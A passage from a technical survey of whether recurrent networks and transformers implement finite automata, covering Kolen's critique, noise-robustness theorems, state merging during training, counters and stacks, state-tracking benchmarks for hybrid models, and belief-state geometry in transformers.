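Kolen did not object to extraction as engineering. An engineer who uses a network only to design a finite automaton discards the network afterwards, so its actual dynamics may not matter. Zhou later separated this goal from a second one, understanding the network. Kolen objected to the claim that extraction had achieved that second goal.

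### Clusters before any training

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland had found groups of hidden states resembling automaton states in a network trained on the Reber grammar, a small automaton over seven letters that psychologists had used to study implicit learning. In a companion paper, *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) raised a different doubt by asking what the hidden states would look like without the training.

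Kolen gave a network with two hidden units random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without training the network, Kolen fed it every Reber string of up to eight letters. The hidden states still fell into neat groups, one for each pair of final letters. These groups matched the automaton because the last two letters determine its state in the Reber grammar. One could always add an output layer that gives each group its correct label, and Kolen suspected that much of training consists of fitting that layer. On this account, the clustering of a network's hidden states, the most cited discovery about trained recurrent networks, is "a property independent of its training".

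Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a short proof of why this happens. Researchers usually start training from small random weights. With small weights, reading a symbol brings any two hidden states closer together:

|f(h, x) − f(h′, x)| ≤ c · |h − h′|, with c below 1

A function with this property is a contraction. If two histories end in the same r symbols, the network applies the same r contractions to both. For N units with values between 0 and 1, the two hidden states then lie no further apart than

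cʳ · √N

With 16 units and c = 0.5, two hidden states start at most 4 apart. After ten shared symbols, they are less than 0.004 apart, whatever came earlier. Histories with the same recent symbols therefore lead to nearby hidden states, which a clustering algorithm will group together.

Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, turned this into a theorem. If the weights are small and the activation function squashes its input into a limited range, the network's update is a contraction, and a definite memory machine can approximate the network as closely as one likes. Such a machine remembers only the last L symbols, for some fixed L, so it is a finite automaton with at most one state for each string of up to L symbols. A researcher can therefore extract an accurate automaton from such a network before it has been trained.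 Hammer and Tiňo also prove that contractive networks with a fixed contraction factor can learn reliably from enough examples, which is not true of recurrent networks in general.

Clusters alone are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned an automaton. Tiňo and colleagues recommend also extracting a machine from the untrained network and using it as a "null" model. Only the improvement over that model can be attributed to training.

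How much this weakens the earlier evidence depends on the language. It matters most where the last few symbols determine the automaton's state, as in the Reber grammar or the last section's language of strings with a 1 in fifth place from the end. Parity is different because a 1 followed by a hundred zeros and a 0 followed by a hundred zeros have the same last hundred symbols but opposite parities. In the 16-unit network above, their hidden states would be less than 10⁻²⁹ apart, too close for any practical output layer to separate.

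None of the seven Tomita grammars depends only on recent symbols. Even the first, which allows only ones, requires the network to remember a single zero until the string ends. When a network classifies long Tomita strings correctly and an extracted automaton agrees with it throughout, small initial weights can't explain the result.

Kolen's two papers are also in tension with each other. Chaos requires nearby hidden states to separate, while contraction brings them together, so a network that contracts everywhere cannot be sensitive to initial conditions. A network that computes parity for inputs of every length falls between these extremes, because it must keep "even" and "odd" states apart indefinitely while preventing small differences within each group from ever affecting the answer.

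### What follows from tolerating noise

*The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996) proves that if a network reliably recognizes a regular language, its hidden space must contain a separate region for each state of the language's minimal automaton. A network started anywhere in a region gives the same outputs as the automaton started in the corresponding state. The theorem assumes that noise can shift the hidden state by up to some fixed distance at every step, and that the network's answers are still always correct.

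The textbook section *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (the abbreviation stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network) builds a definition on this result. A network behaves as a given finite-state machine if, among other conditions,

f(Xⱼ, x) ⊆ Xᵢ whenever δ(qⱼ, x) = qᵢ

Here Xⱼ is the region for state qⱼ. If the automaton goes from qⱼ to qᵢ when it reads x, the network must send every point in Xⱼ to a point in Xᵢ. This is the map φ from section 1, stated in terms of regions. By Casey's theorem, the regions also have some thickness, so a small disturbance does not push the hidden state out of the right one.

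This theorem directly answers Kolen's first argument. Points inside a region may drift apart at any speed, provided they all move to the same next region. A researcher who finds the right regions will see no nondeterminism. But the theorem only guarantees that such regions exist. They may have awkward shapes that k-means or a grid of boxes could easily miss.

Casey also derived the corollary that a noisy network of this kind can recognise only regular languages. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, found an error in the proof. It relied on the false claim that a closed and bounded space can contain only finitely many separate sets with a non-empty interior. The intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on are a counterexample, because they are infinitely many separate intervals between 0 and 1. Casey (1998), in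 *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, accepted that the proof was incorrect and supplied a new one.

The conclusion itself is easy to motivate, because noise sets a minimum size that the shrinking intervals lack:

1. Suppose noise can move the hidden state to any point within distance ε, the hidden space is bounded, and the network is always right.
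2. Take two histories that need different automaton states. Some continuation then calls for different answers after each.
3. If noise could bring both histories to the same hidden state, the network would give the same answer to that continuation both times, and one answer would be wrong.
4. So the balls of radius ε around the two hidden states cannot overlap.
5. Only finitely many balls of the same size fit in a bounded space without overlapping. There are therefore finitely many groups of histories, and by the Myhill–Nerode theorem the language is regular.

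This argument gives a finite but enormous limit on the number of states. For 100 units with values between −1 and 1, and noise of up to 0.1 on each, the limit is 11¹⁰⁰ states, or roughly 10¹⁰⁴. Noise therefore guarantees that an automaton exists, but it may be far too large to fit on a page.

Under some kinds of noise, such as Gaussian noise, any hidden state can occur after any input, so no network could meet Casey's condition that it is never wrong. Maass and Orponen therefore require only that the network give the right answer with probability at least ½ + ρ, for some fixed ρ above zero. They assume that the hidden space is bounded and that the noise has a reasonably smooth probability density, which may jump only at the borders between finitely many pieces of the space. They prove that the language must then be regular, however small the noise is, however long the network computes and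 however precise its weights are. Siegelmann and Sontag's network that can simulate any program, used in the last section's undecidability proof, works only if there is no noise at all.

Maass and Orponen also prove a converse, that every regular language over two symbols can be recognised without error by some recurrent network despite any sufficiently small bounded noise. So regular languages are exactly the ones that networks with a bounded hidden space can recognise despite a little noise.

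Maass and Orponen's theorem is less helpful for finding the automaton inside the network, because its proof uses probability distributions over hidden states, rather than regions of the hidden space, as the automaton's states. The theorem does establish that the network's behaviour is regular. Casey obtains a region for each state by making the stronger assumption of perfect reliability.

Both theorems are about networks that tolerate noise, which ordinary training does not necessarily produce. The network in section 1 that misclassified nine out of ten long strings did not meet Casey's conditions. The requirement that values be bounded also excludes LSTM cell states and ReLU networks, whose values have no upper limit. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces networks that meet Casey's conditions.

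Some early evidence favored the automaton explanation. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, Manolios and Fanelli trained networks with two recurrent layers on short strings only, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. The networks often classified every test string correctly, and Manolios and Fanelli observed that they emulated finite automata. In Kolen's example, differences smaller than 0.02 had changed the output by step 7. If these networks had been similarly sensitive in ways that mattered to the answer, a thousand steps would have been ample for errors to appear. But the networks didn't always classify every string correctly, and correct answers alone don't show where the hidden states are.

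### Watching states merge

Van Rossem and Saxe trained their 100-unit network to predict the parity of every string of zeros and ones up to length 10, about 2,000 strings. They used plain gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and added no regularisation (an extra term or rule that favours simpler solutions). After every pass through the data they extracted an automaton, treating two hidden states as the same if the distance between them was within a hundredth of the standard deviation of all the hidden states.

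In Van Rossem and Saxe's experiment, the weights were small and random at the start, and the automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs. This stage amounts to the untrained control that Tiňo and colleagues asked for. The automaton then grew into a complete prefix tree of the training strings, which is pure memorisation. Just as the training error reached zero, states began to merge. When enough had merged, the automaton became finite, and the error on longer strings fell at every length at once. The test strings had up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times more than any in training.

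The training objective doesn't reward merging, since the tree already fits the data. To explain why merging happens, Van Rossem and Saxe start from the fact that a network's output changes smoothly with its hidden state. Suppose two histories have nearby hidden states and the same target, and the network is right about the first but wrong about the second. Moving the second hidden state towards the first moves its output towards the correct answer. Gradient descent will sometimes do this because it is the quickest way to reduce the error.

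To make the idea precise, they model just two nearby hidden states, which training can move freely. They approximate the outputs after each continuation by linear functions of the hidden state. Under these assumptions the distance d between the two ends up at

d² = ½A + √(¼A² + B²)

The term B² is proportional to the squared difference between the two histories' targets, averaged over all continuations in the training data. The term A is the initial squared distance minus a quantity that grows with the number of continuations, N, and with how strongly the outputs respond to the gap between the hidden states. The final distance is zero when B is zero and A is negative.

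B is zero only if the two histories have the same target after every continuation in the data. This is Myhill and Nerode's criterion again, restricted to the training set. Whether A is negative depends, roughly, on the condition

K < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

where K is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture, m is the length of the shorter history and n the length of the shortest continuation. G is the average factor by which one update shrinks distances at the start of training. It is a cousin of the contraction factor c, and smaller initial weights make it smaller. In the parity experiment n is 0, so the right-hand side is N/Gᵐ. More data, smaller initial weights and longer histories all make a merger more likely.

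The experiments support each part of this. Histories below a certain length did not merge, which helps explain why the finished network had redundant copies of "even" and "odd". When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the initial weights, they found a sharp boundary. All the networks had fitted their training data, but those on one side of the boundary stayed trees and scored 50 per cent on strings of 100 symbols, no better than guessing, while those on the other side scored 100 per cent.

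Van Rossem and Saxe also report that 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged and that every pair agreed on all future outputs. This agreement is expected once a network gives the right answer for every training string, because two strings with practically the same hidden state must then have the same parity, and two strings with the same parity agree on every continuation. The discovery is that the states merged at all, while the count confirms that the extraction worked as intended.

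The simple model does not explain why the tree appears first, because the two hidden states of an agreeing pair only move closer in that model. A second version lets the states move at different speeds. The network applies its update more often to a long history than to a short one, so training shifts the long history's hidden state faster. One state can then overtake the other, and the two separate before they meet. In the trained network, this early separation was more common among pairs of very different length, as the second model predicts.

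Van Rossem and Saxe found that the average distance between hidden states never decreased during training, and that the states as a whole spread out while the merging pairs came together. The merging therefore wasn't caused by the whole hidden space shrinking. Such shrinkage would have brought more and more pairs within a fixed cut-off without any structure forming, making the merging an illusion like the clusters in Kolen's untrained network.

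An objection like Kolen's remains, because states count as merged when they are within a hundredth of a standard deviation of each other, and a difference that small could still grow. If it doubled at every step, it would exceed a full standard deviation after seven steps. Even if it grew by 0.05 per cent per step, it would do so within 10,000 steps. The near-zero error on the longest strings makes it very unlikely that these differences grow in any direction that affects the output, but they might still grow in other directions.

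Van Rossem and Saxe saw similar behaviour with tanh units instead of ReLU units, and with tasks defined by randomly generated automata of up to seven states instead of parity. These are still small problems, and the theory does not account for noise, regularisation or interactions among more than two hidden states.

Merrill and Tsilivis had found the same effect three years earlier, in networks that learned the Tomita grammars. Their networks reached perfect accuracy within one or two passes through the training data, and training continued for about twenty more. On the sixth grammar, the network had 100 per cent accuracy after both 2 and 20 passes, but the later version yielded the correct automaton from far fewer strings. For every grammar except the seventh, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall as training went on, with some sudden jumps upwards.

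Merrill and Tsilivis call this implicit merging. It is an example of implicit regularisation, a preference for simpler solutions that comes from the training procedure. Van Rossem and Saxe's experiment gives cleaner evidence that gradient descent alone is responsible, because Merrill and Tsilivis used the optimiser AdamW with its default settings, which usually include a slight pull of the weights towards zero. They found that the weights nevertheless grew during training. As a speculative explanation, they suggest that the weights grow until the tanh units saturate, which would bring the network close to a literal finite automaton.

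These comparisons over time also weaken the suspicion that the automaton is a product of the extraction method. Merrill and Tsilivis applied the same method, with the same tolerance, to one network at two moments when its accuracy was the same, and got different results, so the change must have come from the network.

### Where the objection still holds

For regular tasks, Kolen's first argument now looks like a sound warning about method but a poor description of networks that have learned the task well. Such networks can have stable regions, and in the best-studied case one can watch them form. But the sharp boundary in van Rossem and Saxe's results means that researchers can't assume the regions exist. Of two networks with the same architecture and the same perfect training score, one may run a two-state machine and the other a memorised tree. Testing on strings far longer than those in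 the training data tells them apart. Extracting an automaton from the untrained network shows how much structure was there before training. Following many hidden states out of each region, instead of one, would expose the splitting that Kolen described.

The replies are much weaker for tasks that aren't regular. Van Rossem and Saxe themselves expect that an automaton may give an incomplete picture when the data are complex or continuous. If a task has infinitely many groups of histories, merging every pair that agrees still leaves infinitely many states. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, accept that recurrent networks can reliably represent automaton states as regions. They also show that such networks can learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages and generalise in ways that no finite automaton could. Their networks do this by using the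 movement of the hidden state, which dividing the space into regions would discard. By Maass and Orponen's theorem, a network with a bounded hidden space can't do this at every depth if there is any noise. But the automaton that describes its behaviour under noise could still be too large to explain anything, while a machine with a counter or a stack might describe the same behaviour in a few lines.

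## The objection from growing memory

A finite automaton could be the wrong summary of a network even if every hidden state the network reaches lies in a stable region of the kind Casey described. Some tasks need more memory for longer inputs, and some networks have memory that grows to match. Any fixed automaton agrees with such a network only up to a bound. L* extraction from networks trained on balanced parentheses produced a series of such automata with no natural end.

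### The price of depth

An automaton that handles one kind of bracket, nested up to depth m, needs only m + 2 states. It needs m + 1 to track how many brackets are open, from 0 to m, and one more for strings that no continuation can repair, such as `())`.

With several kinds, the number of open brackets is not enough. After `([` the next closing bracket must be `]`, and after `[(` it must be `)`. Every sequence of open brackets has its own closing continuation, so by Myhill and Nerode's criterion each one needs its own state. With k kinds there are kʲ sequences of length j, and the automaton needs

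1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ + 1

states, where the last 1 is the rejecting state.

| Greatest depth | One kind of bracket | Two kinds | Ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 1,112 |
| 10 | 12 | 2,048 | about 11 billion |
| 20 | 22 | 2,097,152 | about 10²⁰ |

A pushdown automaton needs one addition to its short rule to handle several kinds of bracket. It puts the opening brackets themselves on the stack and rejects the string if a closing bracket doesn't match the one on top. This rule is the same at every depth. Someone with the 2,048-state diagram could trace any string of two kinds of bracket down to depth 10, but could work out what happens at depth 11 only by noticing that the diagram repeats one pattern ten times.

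### Stacks and counters inside a network

Recurrent networks can in principle hold a stack. Siegelmann and Sontag's network from the early 1990s, which can simulate any program if it has unlimited precision, does so by imitating a Turing machine, a finite automaton that can also read and write on an unlimited tape. The trick is to store a whole stack of zeros and ones in a single number g between 0 and 1:

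- to push a 0, replace g with g/4 + 1/4;
- to push a 1, replace g with g/4 + 3/4.

If g = 0 represents the empty stack, pushing a 0 gives 0.25, and pushing a 1 on top of that gives 0.8125. Any value of 3/4 or more means a 1 is on top, and reversing the last push (4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25) removes it. Two stacks can serve as a tape, with one stack for each side of the machine's current position.

Every push uses two more binary digits. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) points out that a 32-bit number has room for only about 15 pushes. Siegelmann and Sontag also let their network compute for as long as it needs after reading the input, whereas networks in practice take one step per symbol and then answer. The theorem is about what the equations allow and is weak evidence about what trained networks do.

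Weiss and colleagues therefore asked what different networks can do with finite precision and one step per symbol. An LSTM can use its cell state to count up or down, and the count is exact if its forget and input gates reach 1. A GRU cannot count in this way, because its update is a weighted average:

hₜ = z · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) · candidateₜ

Both terms lie between −1 and 1, so their average does too. A GRU can at most count in small fractions within that range. The same limit applies to an Elman network with tanh units, but not to one with ReLU units.

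They tested this on the language aⁿbⁿ, which consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The following machine recognises it with three states and one counter:

| State | On reading a | On reading b |
|---|---|---|
| reading a's (start) | stay, add 1 | go to "reading b's", subtract 1 |
| reading b's | go to "reject" | stay, subtract 1 |
| reject | stay | stay |

The counter machine accepts a string if it finishes in the state "reading b's" with the counter at zero. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten units, on strings with n up to 100. The LSTM was right up to n = 256. The GRU made errors within its training range, accepting strings with one b too many once n passed 38. On random test strings with n up to about 200, the LSTM scored 100 per cent and the GRU 87 per cent.

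Past 256, the LSTM rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted strings with one extra b. Its gates never reached exactly 1, so it might add 0.99 for each a and subtract 0.98 for each b, and the difference built up. It had not run out of precision, since a 32-bit number can store every whole number up to about 16.8 million. A slightly faulty counter explains this error well, but a finite list of states gives no reason to expect it.

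*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) ranks saturated networks, in which every unit acts as a switch, by how many configurations they can reach on inputs of up to n symbols. For Elman networks and GRUs, this number stays fixed as n grows, so they are finite automata. For LSTMs, it grows like a power of n, as it does for a machine with a few counters, which is slower than the exponential growth a stack requires.

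The number of settings that a fixed set of counters can reach grows as a power of the input length n, while the number of orders in which two kinds of opening bracket can appear grows exponentially. After 30 symbols, three counters that each lie between −30 and 30 have 61³ = 226,981 possible settings. But 30 opening brackets of two kinds can come in 2³⁰ orders, over a billion, and each order needs its own configuration. Combining the counters with a hundred automaton states gives only about 23 million configurations. A saturated LSTM can therefore match one kind of bracket at any depth, but not two kinds at every depth.

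Merrill and colleagues also prove that LSTMs can go beyond weighted automata, which Wei and colleagues used for natural language. Take strings of a's followed by b's, and let the output be the number of a's minus the number of b's, or 0 if that is negative. Write the outputs in a table with a row for each number of a's and a column for each number of b's:

| | no b | b | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| no a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
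| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| aaa | 3 | 2 | 1 |

After the first two rows, each new row has a nonzero entry in a column where all the earlier rows have zeros, so no combination of earlier rows can produce it. A weighted automaton with s states can produce at most s rows that are independent in this sense. So no finite number of states is enough to compute the function, although an LSTM with a single cell can compute it.

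Networks without an unbounded cell state can still count over a limited range. Wiles and colleagues describe an Elman network with two hidden units that learned to predict the next symbol in aⁿbⁿ. While the network reads a's, its hidden state spirals in towards a fixed point, and each step multiplies its distance from that point by about 0.775. At the first b, the hidden state jumps close to a second fixed point, then spirals away from it, and each step multiplies the distance by about 1.36. The two factors nearly cancel, so the hidden state crosses an output boundary after about as many b's as there were a's. The network then predicts the start of a new string.

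The count is stored as a distance from the fixed point, which is multiplied by 0.775 at each step. After roughly 70 a's, the distance is too small for a 32-bit number to resolve near that point. Training causes problems at smaller counts, because the useful weights lie very close to values at which the spiral changes direction, and gradient descent repeatedly found the solution and lost it. Many networks trained on n from 1 to 11 were also right for 12 and 13, and one reached 18. A search that kept only changes that improved the network did better, and one network it produced reached n = 49.

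### Fixed states and growing stores

LSTMs are no longer the main alternative to transformers. State-space models such as Mamba, and related linear recurrent networks such as Gated DeltaNet, also have a state of fixed size, but they update it linearly, so engineers can train them on all positions of a text in parallel. A transformer's cache grows with the text, because it holds two vectors per token in every attention layer. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) reports that the cache of a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters takes 0.60 gigabytes at 3,000 tokens and 25.77 gigabytes at 128,000, while the state of a comparable Mamba2 model takes 26 megabytes at any length.

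Many recent models combine recurrent and attention layers. In Qwen3.5-4B, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026), the recurrent layers store about 12.6 million numbers, and the attention layers add 16,384 for every token. The two memories are the same size at about 768 tokens, and by 100,000 tokens the attention cache is about 130 times larger.

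A fixed-size state puts a hard limit on long outputs. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) define a fixed-memory model as, in effect, a finite automaton with a rule that gives output probabilities for each state. They prove that such a model must fail on any task whose number of likely answers grows without limit, such as adding longer and longer numbers. Everything the model writes after reading the question depends only on its state at that point. With finitely many states, it has finitely many patterns of answering, and the task eventually requires more. Letting the model write out its reasoning first doesn't help, because the reasoning starts from the same state.

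Despite their growing memory, transformers are in practice worse than recurrent networks at some tasks that a small automaton can do. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, a recurrent network called Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid of the two on short programs. In one task, five variables start with different values, the program swaps them repeatedly, and the model has to give one variable's final value. An automaton needs 120 states for this, one for each arrangement of the values. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps rose, while the other two models stayed nearly perfect. In another task, the model had to look up one entry in a long list of bits. The transformer was nearly perfect, but the Gated DeltaNet's accuracy fell to 68 per cent on lists of 128 bits, where guessing gives 50.

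The transformer struggles with swaps because it has to combine all of them in a fixed number of layers. Under a standard but unproved conjecture about circuits, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for every length. The Gated DeltaNet needs the right kind of update too. Part of its update multiplies the state by

I − βkkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number that the network computes at each step. Take k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, this turns the pair (x, y) into two copies of their average, which loses track of which was which. With β = 2, it turns (x, y) into (y, x), which is a swap. Some versions of the architecture limit β to at most 1. Such a version scored 22 per cent after 128 swaps, about the level of guessing among five values.

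Tests on longer inputs give similar results, with limits on both sides. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of variable-tracking problems at four levels of difficulty. At the first level, programs write each variable once. At the second they overwrite variables with new values, at the third they add to the current values, and at the fourth they swap values between variables. Finite automata can solve all four levels. The researchers trained models of 275 million parameters on programs with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on programs with up to 64,000.

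| Model | First three levels | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | learned the first two within the training range; at best reached about 10 times that length | not fully learned even within the training range |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | correct up to 64,000 updates | learned, but failed just past the training range |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | correct up to 64,000 updates | learned, and held up to about 10 times the training length |

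Commercial models do better on the easy levels but have the same weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models handled the first two levels well but fell to chance on the last two when inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Two further results suggest why a growing memory does not produce an automaton. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add numbers modulo m, which generalises parity. Training recurrent networks at one length improved their performance at others. Transformers shared little or nothing between lengths, and training on one length sometimes made performance on another worse. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that the number of open brackets accounts for at most 42 per cent of the variation in a transformer's activations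 on bracket strings, while the full string read so far accounts for about 97 per cent. This transformer did not need to reduce the history to a count, because every token was still available.

### Every real network is finite

Defenders of finite automata reply that no real network has unlimited precision or reads unlimited text, so every real network has finitely many states and some finite automaton describes it exactly. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) note in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* that a network of d units with p bits each can have at most 2ᵖᵈ states.

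The answer is correct, but it has the problem described in section 1 that a list this long explains nothing. A hundred units at only 16 bits each can have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ configurations, or about 10⁴⁸¹. A transformer that reads at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of full length. The bound also depends only on the size of the memory, so training doesn't change it, and it is the same for a network that counts and one that doesn't.

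Wiles and colleagues compare a network to an ordinary computer. A machine with four gigabytes of memory is strictly a finite automaton with 2 to the power 2³⁵ states, but programmers think of it as a Turing machine that sometimes runs out of memory. The Turing machine view gives better predictions. If someone doubles the memory, a programmer expects the same program to handle larger inputs, whereas anyone describing the machine as a finite automaton has to list its states again from scratch.

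The minimal automaton can be far smaller than these bounds, as parity shows. The network that reached n = 49 on aⁿbⁿ is a fairer test, because an automaton with about 100 states would describe its behaviour and fit on a large sheet of paper. Wiles and colleagues still prefer to describe the network in terms of two matched spirals. During training, it jumped from n = 42 to n = 49, which meant handling strings 14 symbols longer than any it had been given. In the automaton description, many new states appeared at once and happened to continue the old pattern, whereas in the spiral description a small change in the weights brought the two spirals' rates closer together.

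Finite precision also does not give one agreed machine for each architecture. In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) trace conflicting theorems about what recurrent networks can recognise to different assumptions about arithmetic, and they call it an open question which assumptions suit the models people use. Rounding can even let a network recognise languages that it could not recognise with exact arithmetic. An earlier theorem shows that, with exact arithmetic, a Gated DeltaNet with β limited to 1 cannot determine whether a string of a's has even length. The StateBench researchers constructed one that can, but only because of rounding errors.

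### How deeply real inputs nest

A better defence is that people rarely produce deeply nested sentences. Hewitt and colleagues cite studies that only rarely found clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses to a depth greater than 3. If a network never receives input nested 11 deep, it hardly matters that the automaton fails at that depth. If the network only has to remember whether the subject of each unfinished clause is singular or plural, there are two kinds of bracket, and an automaton that handles nesting up to depth 3 has 16 states.

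For this narrow task the defence succeeds. It weakens as the number of things to remember grows. With 100,000 kinds of bracket, roughly one for each word in a large vocabulary, depth 3 already requires about 10¹⁵ states. Hewitt and colleagues prove that an LSTM needs only

3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m

units for k kinds of bracket and depth m, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That comes to 150 units for the same task. Their construction divides the cell state into m slots, one for each level of nesting. An opening bracket goes into the first empty slot, a closing bracket clears the last full one, and the gates select the slot. The network's size grows in proportion to depth while the automaton grows exponentially, because the network stores the levels separately and the automaton needs a state for every combination of them.

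They also trained LSTMs of exactly this size. With 128 kinds of bracket and depth 5, the formula gives 100 units, and there are 128⁵, or about 34 billion, possible full stacks. After training on 20 million tokens, the network's error in closing brackets was below 1 in 10,000, even on strings up to twice as long as those in training. It can't have seen more than a small fraction of the stacks, so it did not learn a separate response to each. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that such networks are "not simply learning" a list of "structureless DFA states". The experiment measured only the networks' predictions, so it does not establish that they use slots in the way the construction does. But it does separate two claims that defenders tend to merge, since the network may organise its memory as a stack even though bounded nesting makes the language regular.

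### A small automaton with a separate memory

Both sides could accept an explanation in two parts, a small automaton that makes the decisions and a separate memory that it operates. The three-state machine for aⁿbⁿ is one example.

Researchers in the 1990s built this division into their networks. They gave a recurrent network an external stack and trained it to push and pop, so the network itself only had to act as the automaton. Wiles and colleagues report that researchers could sometimes find a small, stable set of states in the trained network and combine it with the stack to write down a pushdown automaton. Wang and colleagues later pursued a similar division inside the LSTM, using training that shifts counting into the cell state.

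Malach and colleagues apply the idea to current models. Their theorem about fixed memory no longer holds if the model can repeatedly read from and write to an external store. They trained a Mamba model to add numbers of up to five digits while moving pointers through such a store, and it could then add numbers of 1,000 digits. Adding by columns suits a small controller, because the controller only has to remember whether to carry a 1 to the next column. However, the training examples spelled out each step of the procedure, so the experiment is evidence only that a network can learn to be such a controller when shown how.

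Hybrid language models may develop a looser division of labour on their own. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 two contexts, each with its own small dictionary and instruction about which language to answer in. They combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from the other. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the answer took its facts from the cache and its language from the recurrent state. With the recurrent state alone, the models could not look up any entries. The cache therefore works as a store and the recurrent state steers the output, but nobody has shown that the steering part has only a few distinct states.

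Two-part explanations also lose the guarantee that two perfect extractions agree. A counter and a stack can both match a single kind of parenthesis, so finding out which one a network uses requires looking at its internal state. To do this, Weiss and colleagues plotted the LSTM's ten cell-state entries while it read 1,000 a's and then 1,000 b's. The network gave the wrong answer on this string, but the plot showed it counting up and then down.

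## A third view: a finite machine in the data, continuous beliefs in the network

The string read so far always determines which state a parity automaton is in, but ordinary data often leaves the state of its source uncertain. A listener may be unsure for several sentences whether a speaker is joking, even if joking and serious are the only two possibilities. Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and their colleagues argue that a network trained to predict such data must also infer the source's state from what it emits, and that to predict well it has to keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the source might be in.

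The argument comes from computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer must remember about a process's past to predict its future as well as possible.

### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov model has a set of states, usually finite. At each step it emits a token and makes a random transition between states. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model with one matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ for each token x. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a model in state i emits x and moves to state j.

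A small example appears in *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026). It has two conditions, A and B, and with both of its adjustable probabilities set to ½ it works like this:

| Condition | Emits 0, moves to A | Emits 1, moves to A | Emits 1, moves to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | never | ½ | ½ |
| B | ½ | never | ½ |

The matrices, row by row, are T⁽⁰⁾ = [0, 0; ½, 0] and T⁽¹⁾ = [½, ½; 0, ½]. Write the belief state as a row of probabilities η = (probability of A, probability of B). When token x arrives, the observer multiplies by the matrix for x and rescales the result so that it adds up to one:

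η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

Suppose the observer starts at (½, ½) and sees two 1s.

1. The first 1 gives (½, ½) T⁽¹⁾ = (¼, ½). The sum is ¾, so the new belief is (⅓, ⅔).
2. The second 1 gives (⅓, ⅔) T⁽¹⁾ = (1/6, ½). The sum is ⅔, so the new belief is (¼, ¾).

A 0 removes all doubt, because only B can emit it and the machine then moves to A. The belief becomes (1, 0). After a 0 followed by n ones, it is

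(1/(n+1), n/(n+1))

and the probability that the next token is 0 is n/(2(n+1)), which runs 0, ¼, ⅓, ⅜ and so on without ever repeating. If we apply Myhill and Nerode's criterion to probabilities instead of accept-or-reject answers, every value of n therefore needs its own state. A machine with two conditions has produced infinitely many belief states.

This happens because A can emit a 1 and then either stay or move. In a deterministic automaton the symbol fixes the next state, so an observer who learns the state once always knows it afterwards. A three-state automaton can recognise the strings this machine can produce, which are those without 00, so an observer needs the infinite list only to know how likely each string is.

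Even then, a finite automaton can closely approximate the correct predictions. One with 11 states could count the ones since the last 0, treating all counts of ten or more as the same state. Its predictions would be wrong only after runs of ten or more ones, which follow about one 0 in a hundred, and then by less than 0.05. The practical question is therefore how many states a given accuracy requires.

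### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on a process called Mess3, which has three conditions and three tokens, one typical of each condition. Emneby, Yocum and Allen studied the same trained network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) and reported the process's settings. At each step, the process stays in its condition with probability 0.9, then emits the token typical of its current condition with probability 0.85. An observer who starts with no information and sees the first token assigns the three conditions probabilities of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the second token comes next, these become about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

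All possible beliefs about three conditions form a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one condition. Each token's update maps the whole triangle into a smaller patch of it. The next update maps those patches into even smaller ones, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token and recorded its residual stream, the vector of 64 numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. They then computed the correct belief for every input and fitted a linear regression:

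belief ≈ W · activation + c

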